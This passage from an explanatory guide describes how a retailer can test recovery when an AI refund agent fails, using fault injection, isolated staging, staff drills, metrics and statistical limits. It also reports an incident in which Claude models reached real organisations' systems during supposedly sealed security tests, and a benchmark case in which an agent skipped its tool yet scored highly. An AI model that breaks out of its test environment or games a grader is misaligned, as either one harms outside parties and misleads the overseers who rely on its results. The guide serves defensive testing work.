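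People from another department can play the customers, but they should be less cooperative than colleagues usually are. A few might ignore the request for repayment, one might argue, and one might send the money back twice. Partner firms cause other problems. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* includes disruptions to business processes, such as a late approval, a changed data format or a partner's system rejecting the agent's output. AWS thinks teams miss these most often, because every system still responds and monitoring shows no problem. For example, the warehouse might rename a column in its list of returned goods, causing the agent to read every parcel as returned.

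A simulator can have faults of its own. Li wrote 31 small tests with scripted agents to check that requests meant to arrive late did so and that repeated identifiers prevented duplicates. The retailer can also compare the simulator's reply times and error rates with last month's log of requests to the real provider.

### Checking that the copy is sealed off

Before staff deliberately make the agent send wrong refunds, they need to be certain that none can leave the test environment. A network diagram or a supplier's assurance isn't enough.

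In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests that were meant to run in isolated environments. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the earliest cases dated from April, and two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic's follow-up post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributed the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

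Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that neither it nor its testing partner had known about the misconfiguration. Anthropic found the three incidents months after the first one, by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Its instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, which was false, and the instructions would not have blocked a connection anyway. These were security tests, and Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a refund agent is far less likely to look for a way out. But a refund agent can reach production without looking for a way out if somebody has left the real payment provider's address in its settings or, as at PocketOS, a production key within its reach.

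The retailer should test the isolation from inside the copy, using the agent's own account. Staff try to reach the real payment provider, mail system and customer database, and every attempt should fail. They should choose requests that do no harm if one succeeds, such as a one-penny refund to the company's own card. They also search the copy's files, settings and agent memory for production keys. During the drill, someone with the authority to end the exercise watches production for requests from staging. Staff should repeat the checks after every change to the network or the test tools, since a change may open a new connection to production.

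### Injecting a fault, step by step

Waiting for the payment provider to lose a reply by itself could take months, so testers cause the failure themselves. They put a small program, an interceptor, between the agent's software and the simulated provider. The interceptor can pass a message on, delay it, change it or drop it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, used this approach on groups of agents that send messages to one another, and their procedure adapts well to a drill:

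1. Write down what should happen. For a lost payment reply, staff should find the refund in the action ledger, look it up at the provider, and send no second payment.
2. Choose the fault and the exact point where it occurs.
3. Do a clean run with the interceptor in place but changing nothing, to make sure that the interceptor itself causes no trouble.
4. Inject the fault and confirm that it landed. The simulated provider's books should show the refund as paid, and the retailer's log should show no reply.
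5. Follow the consequences through the ledger, the customer record and the clerks' decisions.
6. Remove the fault, reset the copy, and compare the result with the clean run.

A test of a lost reply depends on when the test software drops the message. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), the target accepts the request, starts work, commits the effect and generates a response before the test software drops that response. If the interceptor drops the request on its way in, the retailer sees the same silence, but the money never moves and the test covers a different fault. The refund example needs both faults, because two of the three unanswered refunds went through and the third did not. Li made such cases look identical to the agent, and the drill should make them look identical to the clerks.

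People often skip the fourth step, checking that the fault reached its target. Zhou and colleagues set aside runs that ended before the fault could occur, and analysed only the 15,882 in which the fault had demonstrably reached its target. A retailer that skips this check may conclude that its clerks handled a fault that never occurred.

The fifth step often reveals damage that nobody noticed at the time. Zhou and colleagues found that no error appeared when the fault occurred in 20.7% of the failed runs for which they had complete records. The figure rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing, because the receiving agent continued with the rest of the message.

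AWS does not specify whether teams should inject faults in a shared staging environment or a separate one. Using the shared environment catches new faults sooner, but a separate one limits the damage while testers are still experimenting. A separate environment is the sensible choice for a drill that destroys backups.

### What the fault benchmarks measured

Two benchmarks have tested agents with injected faults. The first, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), came out in January 2026, although the paper is dated a year earlier. It covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, in 1,280 runs. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old by then, each with two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which also has the model reflect on its failures.

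| Injected fault | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% |
| Incomplete replies only | 97.50% |
| Mixed faults | 96.25% |
| "Too many requests" errors only | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that limits on the number of requests do the most harm. But each row covers 80 runs, and the best and worst rows differ by only four. The benchmark's headline result, a fall from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks and adding distractions, not from tool faults. Without help, ReAct agents got past 38 of the 47 errors they met, and Reflexion agents got past 35 of 52.

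The timeout result is less reassuring than it looks because Gupta's software returned an error instead of running the tool. The action never took place, so repeating it was always safe. An agent that resends every unanswered payment would do very well on this test, but at the refund desk it would pay customers twice whenever the first payment had gone through.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, published in October 2026, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues based the faults they injected on real reports. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools, and a language model classified 14,829 of them as failures. About 70% of the failures were explicit error messages. The rest included wrong or malformed results, long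 delays, and calls that never returned. They then injected faults in the same proportions into 25 tasks, which they ran with two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent programs.

Another language model scored how well the agents completed the task, and the average fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. Agents still finished more than 90% of the runs with faults, so counting finished jobs would have hidden most of the damage. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, though the data are too uncertain to rule out a modest advantage. In one run, an agent asked to convert units answered from memory without calling the conversion tool, so no fault could affect its answer, and it scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

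This mix of faults doesn't suit the refund desk very well, because a lost payment reply is usually temporary and most of the faults in the mix are not. People report problems that persist, so 91.3% of the weight went to faults that affected every later call once they began. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary. The injected errors and hangs also stopped the request before it reached the tool, as Gupta's timeouts did, so neither benchmark contains a payment that went through without a reply.

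Both benchmarks measure whether the agent copes with a fault, but neither includes staff who stop the agent, find the damage or take over the work. Iannillo and colleagues explicitly left out workflows that involve people. The retailer could infer from a good score that staff may need to intervene less often, but not whether they would be able to.

### The faults the refund drill needs

The drill starts with the fault from the example, a version of the instructions that omits the check on returned goods. The other faults should affect the people and tools that are supposed to repair the damage.

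The clerks must not be told which two of the three unanswered refund requests went through. The simulated provider should record the outcomes in its own ledger, which staff can check with their read-only key.

The test should also include failed restores. A simple way is to damage the newest backup so that the database can't load it, and staff have to find an older one and work out what it lacks. A harder test uses a backup that loads normally but is missing the last day's orders. Staff will miss this if they only check that the database starts, but will catch it in a minute if they count the orders or look up a known recent one.

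The last fault is an expired emergency log-in. Before the drill, the organisers let the password on one clerk's payment account lapse and don't tell her. She finds out when she tries to send her first refund. The drill tests whether she knows whom to call, and whether that person can renew the account without the manager who is on holiday.

Each fault should occur alone at first, so that staff can see what caused a problem, and then the faults should occur together. In Lia and Dipta's experiment with agents, 18.9% of the failures that appeared with all hazards present did not appear in any matching run with a single hazard. Simultaneous faults are also harder for people to handle, because a clerk who is on the phone about her password can't reconcile payments, and the colleague who would normally help her may be looking for a backup.

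### Shadow running and canaries

Even a good copy of production contains only the oddities its builders knew about. Two further steps therefore try a new version on real cases before it handles all of the desk's work.

In a shadow run, the new version receives live cases and makes its decisions, but nobody acts on them. The old version or the clerks handle the customers as usual. If the faulty instructions had run in shadow for those 40 minutes, the agent would have disagreed with the clerks on all 40 cases without paying anyone. The shadow agent needs a read-only key and its own memory, because otherwise it could change an order or leave a note that the live agent could read.

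A shadow run is a good time to practise version rollback. Staff can swap the old version back in under real load, time the swap, and find out whether the old model is still available. They can't test effect rollback, since there are no effects to undo. Long cases also become unrealistic, because the agent's decisions don't change the records it sees. For example, a shadow agent that decides to pay a refund will find no refund when it looks at the order again.

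A canary is a new version that handles a small share of real cases. If the faulty version had handled only 5% of the 60 cases an hour, it would have sent 2 wrong refunds instead of 40 in 40 minutes. The small share also slows detection. At that rate, a fault that affects one case in 50 would take almost 17 hours on average to appear, so a first morning without errors is weak evidence that the new version works.

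The canary gives the first real evidence about effect rollback, because the provider, the customers and their banks are no longer simulated. If those 2 wrong refunds occur, the retailer learns whether it can recall them and how long that takes. It can also test this without waiting for a mistake, by having an employee buy something with her own card, refunding her, and then trying to get the money back. Staff can use the fee, the delay and what appears on her bank statement to correct the simulator.

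Version rollback is easier at this stage than it will be after full rollout, because the old version is still running and handles 95% of the cases. Staff only have to send it the other 5%. Once the new version handles all the cases and the old one is off, staff would have to restart the old one, which is a different procedure and needs its own test. If the two versions share a memory while running side by side, a wrong note from the canary can cause the old version to make mistakes, and sending all the cases back to the old version won't fix that.

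Before the retailer raises the share from 5% to 50%, staff should deliberately switch the canary off once, during working hours, and finish its open cases by hand. At three cases an hour, they have time to work slowly and write down what was missing.

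## Running the exercise and measuring the result

The retailer should start with exercises that take little staff time and move on to larger ones as the plan improves. A full drill at the refund desk occupies about 15 people for most of a day. It could stall after ten minutes because the runbook gives the phone number of someone who has left, a mistake two people could have caught by reading the page aloud.

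### Four forms of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, staff sit in a room and talk through what they would do in an emergency. A facilitator describes the scenario and asks questions while a data collector takes notes. Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006), in *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, the US government's guidance for its own agencies, write that these exercises usually last two to eight hours. They recommend a short scenario because people given a long one tend to criticize the story and neglect the plan. They also advise holding separate sessions for managers and operational staff before a joint one. At the refund desk, the joint session might reveal that the shift lead thinks she is allowed to switch off the agent, while her manager thinks only he is. Tabletop exercises are good at exposing such disagreements, as well as missing steps and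 outdated contacts.

In a walk-through, staff go to their own desks and open every screen, file and account that the runbook names, without changing anything. They may find that a password has expired, that the staff key can't display refunds, or that they can't open the runbook itself. According to AWS, the most common and most dangerous failure is storing emergency instructions in a system that depends on the one that has failed. AWS recommends keeping offline copies.

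A full drill in staging is what Grance and colleagues call a functional exercise, in which staff do their actual jobs in a simulated environment for several hours to several days. They learn how long each step takes, whether two people's instructions conflict, and whether a restore works. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* lists what teams find when they first attempt a rollback during a real incident: broken stores of old versions, missing permissions, and prompts that don't match the tools. A drill should reveal the same defects before an incident occurs.

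In the most realistic exercise, the retailer turns off the production agent for an hour and clerks serve real customers. If the retailer chooses an hour with about 20 requests, three clerks who settle 30 an hour can keep up, and the director can return the work to the agent if more than 15 customers are waiting. This reveals problems with live accounts and with customers who forget to give an order number. It doesn't test undoing wrong refunds, because nobody should send them on purpose. A safer first step is to have the clerks decide the same cases as the agent while only the agent's decisions take effect.

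Google goes further and deliberately breaks live systems. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded the Disaster Recovery Testing programme, or DiRT, in 2006 to cause failures in critical systems and business processes, according to *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), by Google's Kripa Krishnan, describes it as an annual, company-wide exercise lasting several days. One of the first events, in 2007, imagined zombies in a data centre. Krishnan told Claburn (2013), in *Google Vs. Zombies*, that zombies go after the people, which makes the problem less about machines. The retailer could also simulate the loss of people by declaring that the one engineer who knows the restore procedure is unreachable.

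These accounts show that a large company can run such exercises for years. They don't compare Google with firms that skip the exercises, so they can't show how much the exercises help.

### What changes when staff are not warned

Grance and colleagues recommend inviting participants in writing as early as possible and briefing them again a week or more before the exercise. By contrast, *Weathering the Unexpected by Kripa Krishnan, Google* (2012), an Everything Sysadmin blog post by a contributor to Krishnan's article, describes a "week of hell" at Google in which systems go down "with little or no notice".

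Staff who know the date of a drill will check their passwords the night before and watch the agent's decisions closely. An announced drill is therefore a fair test of the written procedure, but it makes detection and handover look faster than they would normally be. A surprise drill gives more realistic figures for both and shows who is available. It can also cause harm if a clerk mistakes it for a real emergency and warns customers, or if staff dismiss a real emergency as part of the drill.

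The retailer should announce its first drill, since most of the faults will probably be in the plan. For later drills, it can announce a two-week period and keep the day secret. Managers still have to approve the exercise in advance, and somebody has to tell the payment provider if any test could reach its systems.

Nobody normally watches a staging environment, so the organisers of a surprise exercise there have to send its alarms, marked as coming from an exercise, to the people who would receive the live ones. They can also test detection at the live desk by slipping two invented wrong decisions into the sheet a clerk uses for spot checks and timing how long it takes someone to raise the alarm. No request goes to the payment provider.

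Surprises also make people worry about blame. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, says in its exercise handbook that exercises are meant to find deficiencies in the system and the planning, not to test staff's technical competence. A clerk who expects a reprimand for an expired password may borrow a colleague's, so the organisers never learn that hers had expired.

### A script for the refund desk

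Grance and colleagues divide the exercise staff into a director, who runs the exercise; controllers, who introduce events; simulators, who play outside people and organisations; and data collectors, who record what happens. For the refund drill, the director comes from another department so that the desk's manager can take part. One controller operates the interceptor that delays and drops messages, and another watches production for stray requests. Three simulators play the payment provider, the warehouse and the customers. One data collector sits with the clerks and one with the engineers. The players are the manager, the shift lead, an engineer, three clerks who handle new cases and a fourth who handles repairs.

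The players know the date of this first drill but not the fault, which is the missing check on returned goods. Only the exercise staff see the script. The *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is also for planners only, and players must not receive it.

| Time | What the organisers do | What staff should do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:30 | Run ordinary traffic without a fault | Work as usual | Clean logs for comparison |
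| 2:00 | Install the faulty instructions | Notice the wrong refunds, at the latest in the 2:25 spot check | Version log, spot-check sheet |
| When someone orders the stop | Leave three refund requests unanswered, two of them paid | Stop the agent, then look up all three and resend none | Provider's books, action ledger |
| 2:45 | Phone as the warehouse if nobody has noticed the fault | Treat the call as an alarm | Call log |
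| 3:00 | Let the hourly resend job run if it is still on | Have it switched off already | Payments made after the stop |
| When the clerks log in | Leave one clerk's password expired | Call the person who can renew it | Access log |
| When staff fetch a backup | Supply a damaged newest copy | Find an older one and list what it lacks | Restored database |
| Next morning | Move the clock on two weeks and send the customers' replies | Settle every open case | Final records and payments |

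Staff intervene when two of the 20 decisions in a spot check are wrong. If they miss the fault, a phone call from the warehouse alerts them at 45 minutes so that the afternoon isn't wasted. The data collector then records "not detected" instead of a detection time of 45 minutes, because the organisers chose when the call would come.

The script should cover all three phases of Swanson and colleagues' contingency plan, including the return to normal work, which teams may be tempted to skip when the exercise runs late. The exercise ends only after the restored agent has taken its first cases back from the clerks.

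Anyone may end the drill by saying an agreed phrase such as "this is real". The director must abandon it if a request from the copy reaches production, if somebody contacts a real customer by mistake, or if any of the players must respond to a real emergency. The controller then revokes the agent's key in the copy, and the players return to their normal posts. Slow or confused work is no reason to abandon the drill, since the drill is meant to find it.

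All the computers and the data collectors' watches must show the same time. If two clocks differ by five minutes, the error is as long as one interval in the results below. Logs don't record when someone made a decision, so the data collectors note who gave each order and when. At the end, the organisers save a copy of every database before anybody tidies up. They also hold a debrief with the players the same day. Players don't remember times reliably, but only they can explain their decisions, such as why the shift lead waited ten minutes.

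### Six times

Suppose the drill produces these times.

| Interval | From | Until | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The faulty version starts work | Somebody recognises a fault | 25 minutes |
| Decide | Somebody recognises a fault | Somebody with authority orders the stop | 10 minutes |
| Stop | The order | The last refund request leaves the agent | 5 minutes |
| Hand over | The stop | Clerks work at the planned rate | 90 minutes |
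| Restore | The stop | The old version and its data are in place | 150 minutes |
| Verify | The old version is in place | It passes its checks | 90 minutes |

Handover and restoration happen at the same time, so the six figures don't add up to the incident's length of 4 hours and 40 minutes.

Only the first three intervals affect how much damage the agent does. If r is the agent's rate of work, the number of wrong cases N is:

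N = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_stop)

At 60 cases an hour, or one a minute, that gives 1 × (25 + 10 + 5) = 40 cases. If the retailer cuts detection to 5 minutes, for example by having software compare each refund with the warehouse's list of returned goods, the total falls to 1 × (5 + 10 + 5) = 20. Giving the shift lead authority to stop the agent without asking anyone would save at most 10 cases, and a faster switch at most 5. Halving the restore time instead would leave the total at 40 wrong refunds.

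The drill's fault affects every case. Most real faults affect only some, so the formula needs another factor, p, the share of cases that go wrong:

N = p × r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_stop)

A fault in one case out of ten would cause only 4 wrong refunds in 40 minutes. But it is harder to notice, and if detection took 385 minutes, the fault would last 400 minutes and again cause 0.1 × 400 = 40 wrong refunds. A later drill should use a partial fault like this.

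### Counting what staff repaired

To score the repairs, the organisers need to know beforehand how many were possible. For *SecondChance*, a test of how AI agents recover from mistakes, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) looked for a fix for each of 129 mistakes before any agent attempted one. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that none existed for 15, and marked the other 57 as unknown.

In the refund drill, 39 wrong payments went through. The organisers had instructed two of the simulated customers never to reply, so staff could recover 37 at most. If staff recover 35, they have repaired 95% of the 37 and 90% of the 39. The retailer should report both percentages, because the first measures how well its staff did and the second reflects its losses. A case counts as repaired only if the money, the customer's record and the last email agree. The organisers score the one unpaid case separately.

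Completing the task is a poor sign that the repair succeeded. In one of Dokme and colleagues' simulated environments, agents completed their task in 84 runs but left the original mistake, in some cases a duplicate payment, in place in 40 of them. Repairs also don't always last. In another environment, open-weight models with a repair plan fixed the mistake in 57 runs but later reversed the fix in 10 of them. The organisers should therefore count the repairs again after the agent has resumed work and the overnight jobs have run.

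Legitimate work lost is the number of correct changes that staff wiped out during the repair and didn't re-enter. The organisers replay 300 legitimate updates and check which survive. Suppose 2 are missing because someone restored an old order status over a clerk's note, and only 6 of the 300 touched orders under repair. Staff then lost a third of the work they could have damaged, but that share depends on the test's design because the organisers chose how many updates would touch those orders. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), which measures recovery after tampering, has the same limitation. Its experiment makes exactly one legitimate update after each snapshot, so the paper treats the resulting loss as a constant of the design and does not use it to estimate the loss in normal work.

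Sah and colleagues define three measures that apply when staff or software may have repeated or dropped actions. The duplicate effect rate is the share of trials in which an action took effect more than once, and the missing effect rate is the share in which a required effect never happened. The exactly-once rate is the share in which every required effect happened exactly once and the task succeeded. A drill also needs a count of actions whose outcomes are still unknown when it ends.

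The last two measures are the number of cases that clerks completed by hand and their error rate. Two clerks started at 3:10, but the third couldn't log in until 4:10. They settled 95 cases by 6:40 instead of the planned 105, which by the backlog formula left 145 customers waiting. A supervisor rechecked the decisions and found 4 wrong, or 4.2%. Wrong approvals cost the retailer money and wrong refusals cost customers money, so they belong in separate columns.

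That error rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Sah and colleagues ran every task twice, with and without the fault, to separate agents that couldn't do the task from agents that couldn't recover. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the runs without a fault. When the agents that had succeeded faced the same tasks with a fault, they recovered only 46.7% of the time. The retailer can make a similar comparison if each clerk takes the test of 20 past cases the week before the drill. If the three clerks get 1 of those 60 cases wrong, their normal error rate is about 1.7%, and the drill may have made them less accurate, though with so few errors the difference could also be chance.

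### What counts as a fail

The retailer has to write down its limits before the drill, because afterward it will be tempted to choose limits that its results already meet. Two of the limits should come from its recovery objectives.

Suppose the recovery time objective for the refund desk is one hour. A takeover is complete only when the desk reaches its planned rate, so this one missed the objective. The desk didn't reach 30 cases an hour until 90 minutes after the stop, when the third clerk got in. It would have passed only if having two clerks at work, as it did 30 minutes after the stop, counted as a complete takeover.

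The recovery point objective, also one hour, is too lenient here because staff could wipe out all 300 legitimate changes and still meet it. A better objective for this kind of repair is that no legitimate change is permanently lost.

The retailer also needs a limit on the harm the agent does while it is running, such as at most 20 wrong refunds, because neither objective sets one.

| Measure | Result | Limit | Outcome |
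|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds before the stop | 40 | 20 | Fail |
| Time from the stop to the planned manual rate | 90 minutes | 60 minutes | Fail |
| Legitimate changes lost | 2 | 0 | Fail |
| Recoverable cases repaired | 35 of 37 | At least 90% | Pass |
| Duplicate payments | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Actions with an unknown outcome at the end | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Wrong decisions by clerks | 4 of 95 | At most 5% | Pass |

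This drill counts as a failure, even though the desk passed four of the seven measures. Averaging the measures would let a good error rate offset 20 extra wrong refunds and hide which part of the plan needs work. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* likewise reports separately whether a backup was available, whether the restored data matched the original exactly, whether the system then worked, how much was lost, and how long it took.

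Some events should fail the drill whatever the other figures are, such as the agent sending a refund after staff have declared it stopped, or a request reaching the real payment provider. If a planned fault never occurred, for instance because the interceptor let all the replies through, that part of the drill is void and the retailer has to repeat it.

Grance and colleagues end the process with an after-action report, which the person in charge of the plan uses to assign repairs to named people. The retailer can check each repair without another full drill, testing the clerk's renewed password in five minutes the next morning and the new comparison with the warehouse list in an afternoon. Only a full drill can show that the repairs work together, and a single pass would be weak evidence that they do.

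### Looking for a benchmark

A retailer that has repaired 35 of 37 cases will find very little published research to compare that result with. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works, published up to June 2026, related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, and only 27 with a rollback mechanism of any kind. None reported how often recovery succeeded after something had corrupted the agent's information, or what the recovery cost. The survey also found no shared benchmark for comparing the mechanisms.

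The figure of 27 is an estimate. When a second person labelled a sample of the works, the two labellers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that at least one of them had marked as having rollback. The 27 also combine three kinds of rollback: reverting an agent's stored information, undoing a half-finished job, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. The retailer needs the last kind most, and Ding and colleagues say it is rarer than the total suggests. These doubts hardly affect the main finding, because even three times as many works on rollback would be far fewer than 269.

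Researchers have since begun to fill the gap. Dokme and colleagues tested how 12 models recovered from the same 129 mistakes, although two models skipped one of the three environments. A recovery counted as complete if the agent corrected the mistake, left protected data intact and finished the task. Where there was a simulated customer, the agent also had to tell the customer about the mistake. The best model recovered completely in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. Those figures are a reason not to rely on the refund agent to repair 39 payments. They can't serve as a pass mark for the retailer's staff, who have telephones, colleagues and a runbook, and are repairing somebody else's mistakes.

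Evidence from real use is also hard to turn into a benchmark. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected public reports of people using the recovery functions of agent software in their work. Of 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and 10 were unclear. Rollback led to full recovery in 1 of 15 reports. In one of the other 14, a programmer used the undo command in the coding tool Aider to remove a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes, which the refund drill would count as legitimate work lost. Logs did better, with 7 full recoveries and no failures in 25 reports.

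Hapuarachchi warns against reading these numbers as a failure rate. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users came from GitHub issues, where people mostly write when something has broken. AI models also did the initial grading, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The reports are more useful for choosing faults to include in the next drill than for setting a target score.

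The retailer's best comparison is therefore its own previous drill. To make the comparison fair, the retailer has to keep the fault, the traffic and the number of staff the same, and record whether anyone had a warning. If the second drill has four clerks instead of three, a shorter queue may only reflect the extra clerk. When a software supplier advertises a 95% recovery rate, the retailer should ask for the same details, as well as which effects the supplier counted, whether it left out the ones nobody could undo, and whether people or the agent made the repairs.

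## What a passed test does not show

Suppose the retailer fixes the problems its first drill exposed, then passes the next two. A recovery plan that fails half the time would still pass two drills in a row one time in four.

### What the numbers allow

Let p be the chance that a recovery fails. If the drills are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

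(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes in a row, without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

A bound of 78% doesn't mean that the next recovery will probably fail. Taneja and Weber (2026) warn against that reading in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, where they use the formula to decide how long people should keep approving an agent's actions. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of failure on the next attempt after n passes would be 1/(n + 2), which is 25% after two passes and about 8% after ten. Two passes don't show that a plan is good, because a bad plan can also pass twice.

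Each failure raises the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned control programs, uses the looser 90% confidence level. To show a failure rate below 5%, it requires 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

An automated restore test that loads the latest backup every night, counts the orders and looks up a few known ones would reach 59 runs in two months. Full drills take up too much staff time to run that often. At one a quarter, the retailer would need almost 15 years to reach 59, and by then its staff, model and payment provider would probably all have changed.

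Nightly restores are less independent than the formula assumes, because they share one database and one checking program. If the program never checks the newest orders, it can miss a gap there 59 times. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 guide to assessing medical studies, recommends asking, when researchers report no harm, how thoroughly they looked and how many patients they studied for how long. The same questions apply to drills, especially those that end before the overnight jobs run.

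Even with a low failure rate, an agent that acts often is likely to fail at some point. Taneja and Weber calculate that if each action has a 0.5% chance of failing, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure. The refund agent handles 1,000 cases in under 17 hours.

### Drills as a search for defects

A manager could reply that drills are worth running because they find defects, whatever the formula lets the retailer conclude. One drill is enough to reveal that a clerk's password has expired, and the retailer can fix that the next morning without knowing how often recoveries fail.

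This is a good reason to run drills, as long as somebody fixes the defects they expose and tests the fixes. The defects must also exist in the live system. If a clerk's account fails only in staging, the fault is in the copy. Drills should also expose problems that simpler checks would miss. A walk-through could have caught the expired password, but it took people working at the same time to show that one of them would restore an old order status over a clerk's note.

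The reply no longer helps once the retailer cites the pass itself. A drill that finds no problems may mean that the plan is sound, or that staff have learned the script. Apart from the practice it gives them, the drill's value then depends on how closely it resembles a real failure, and it may differ from one in several ways.

### Faults nobody thought to inject

The refund drill includes an expired password and a damaged backup because the organisers thought of them. The founder of PocketOS didn't know his key allowed the deletion, so he could hardly have included it in a drill.

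*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an agent is to fail in a way that testers haven't yet seen. Biologists have the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The classic estimate divides the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of animals caught. If 1,000 staged refund cases produced 20 kinds of failure that occurred exactly once, the chance of a new kind in the next case would be about 2% (20 / 1,000).

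Testers who recalculate an estimate after every case and stop when it looks good will sometimes stop too early because of a lucky run. Li and colleagues guard against this with an imaginary bet against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least some level, such as 10%. At the highest stake, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.1 after every session without a new kind of failure and by 0.1 after every session with one. If the claim is true, the bet gains nothing on average, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. If it grows that much, testers can stop and reject the claim. The full method averages over many stakes and starting points.

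Li and colleagues tried this method on about 5,000 real coding sessions. A language model had picked out the failures, which they sorted into 538 kinds. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%. That is too many drills for anyone to run. The refund agent could work through that many staged cases in about 51 hours, but someone would have to judge them.

The result would also cover only the agent's failures on cases like those in the sample, and it would count a misspelt email the same as an emptied bank account. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't limit the harm from a severe failure too rare to appear in the sample. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases would probably not show up among 3,045, but an agent handling 60 cases an hour around the clock would encounter it about every ten weeks.

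### Outsiders who do not cooperate

In the drill, colleagues played the payment provider and the customers, but real recipients can refuse to return money and hire lawyers. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed it to them anyway. A US district court sided with them in February 2021, and Citibank didn't win its appeal until September 2022. No AI agent was involved, but an agent with access to payments could make the same kind of mistake.

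Staff in the drill recovered 35 of the 39 wrong payments, but the organisers had decided how many customers would repay. If only 60% of real customers sent the money back, the same work would recover about 23. The drill therefore tests whether staff can ask for repayments and process them correctly. To estimate how many customers will repay, the retailer has to look at its past overpayments and the recall terms in its contract with the provider.

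### Damage found weeks later

Staff in the drill noticed the fault within half an hour, before anyone had used the false records. Suppose the retailer instead discovers its wrong refunds after six weeks. By then its stock program has counted each refunded item as returned, and the website has sold 12 of those items to other customers. Correcting the original orders won't let the retailer fill the 12 later sales, because the warehouse never received the items. The accounts team has also closed the month using the wrong figures. If the retailer keeps backups for 30 days, it no longer has a copy from before the fault.

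Agents' errors often surface well after they occur. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. In 88 of them, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the median gap before it became visible was two-thirds of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. These were single tasks, so they don't show how long an error would go unnoticed in a business. An agent's memory can lengthen the delay, because a harmful note written in one ordinary conversation can take effect much later, as Ding and colleagues point out.

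A later drill could test this by planting the fault six weeks back on the test environment's artificial clock and adding the sales, orders and accounts that depend on it. Staff would then have to find out which later work to keep.

### Several failures at once

The refund drill also covers only the case where everything outside the refund desk works. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. An event like that could disable the agent's servers and the clerks' computers at the same time.

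Firms that share a model supplier may also compete for help when it fails. If hundreds of retailers lose the same model on one afternoon, as could have happened in the overlapping outages of September 2026, they may all call the same staffing agency and wait in the same support queue. Each could have passed a drill in which it was the only firm calling for help.

Agents within one firm can pass errors to one another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an invented example in which overloaded agents produce false outputs and other agents accept them as true. If the retailer has a second agent that decides what stock to buy, stopping the refund agent doesn't stop the buying agent from acting on 40 false returns. A drill with only the refund agent doesn't test whether anyone remembers the buying agent, or show which agent they should stop first.

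### Staff who were ready

People may work differently when they know someone is watching. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) studied Medicare patients at US hospitals that had unannounced inspections. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, and the study can't show what staff did differently. But the hospitals didn't know the date in advance, and people in an announced drill have more opportunity to prepare.

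At the refund desk, the warning probably matters most for detection. In the drill, a clerk did the 2:25 spot check on time and caught the fault after 25 minutes. On an ordinary busy day, she might skip that check and catch the fault at the next one, an hour later. With the same 10 minutes to decide and 5 to stop, the agent would send 85 + 10 + 5 = 100 wrong refunds instead of 40.

A surprise drill reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The organisers still choose a day when enough people are at work, and a real fault may begin on a Saturday night.

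### Changes after the pass

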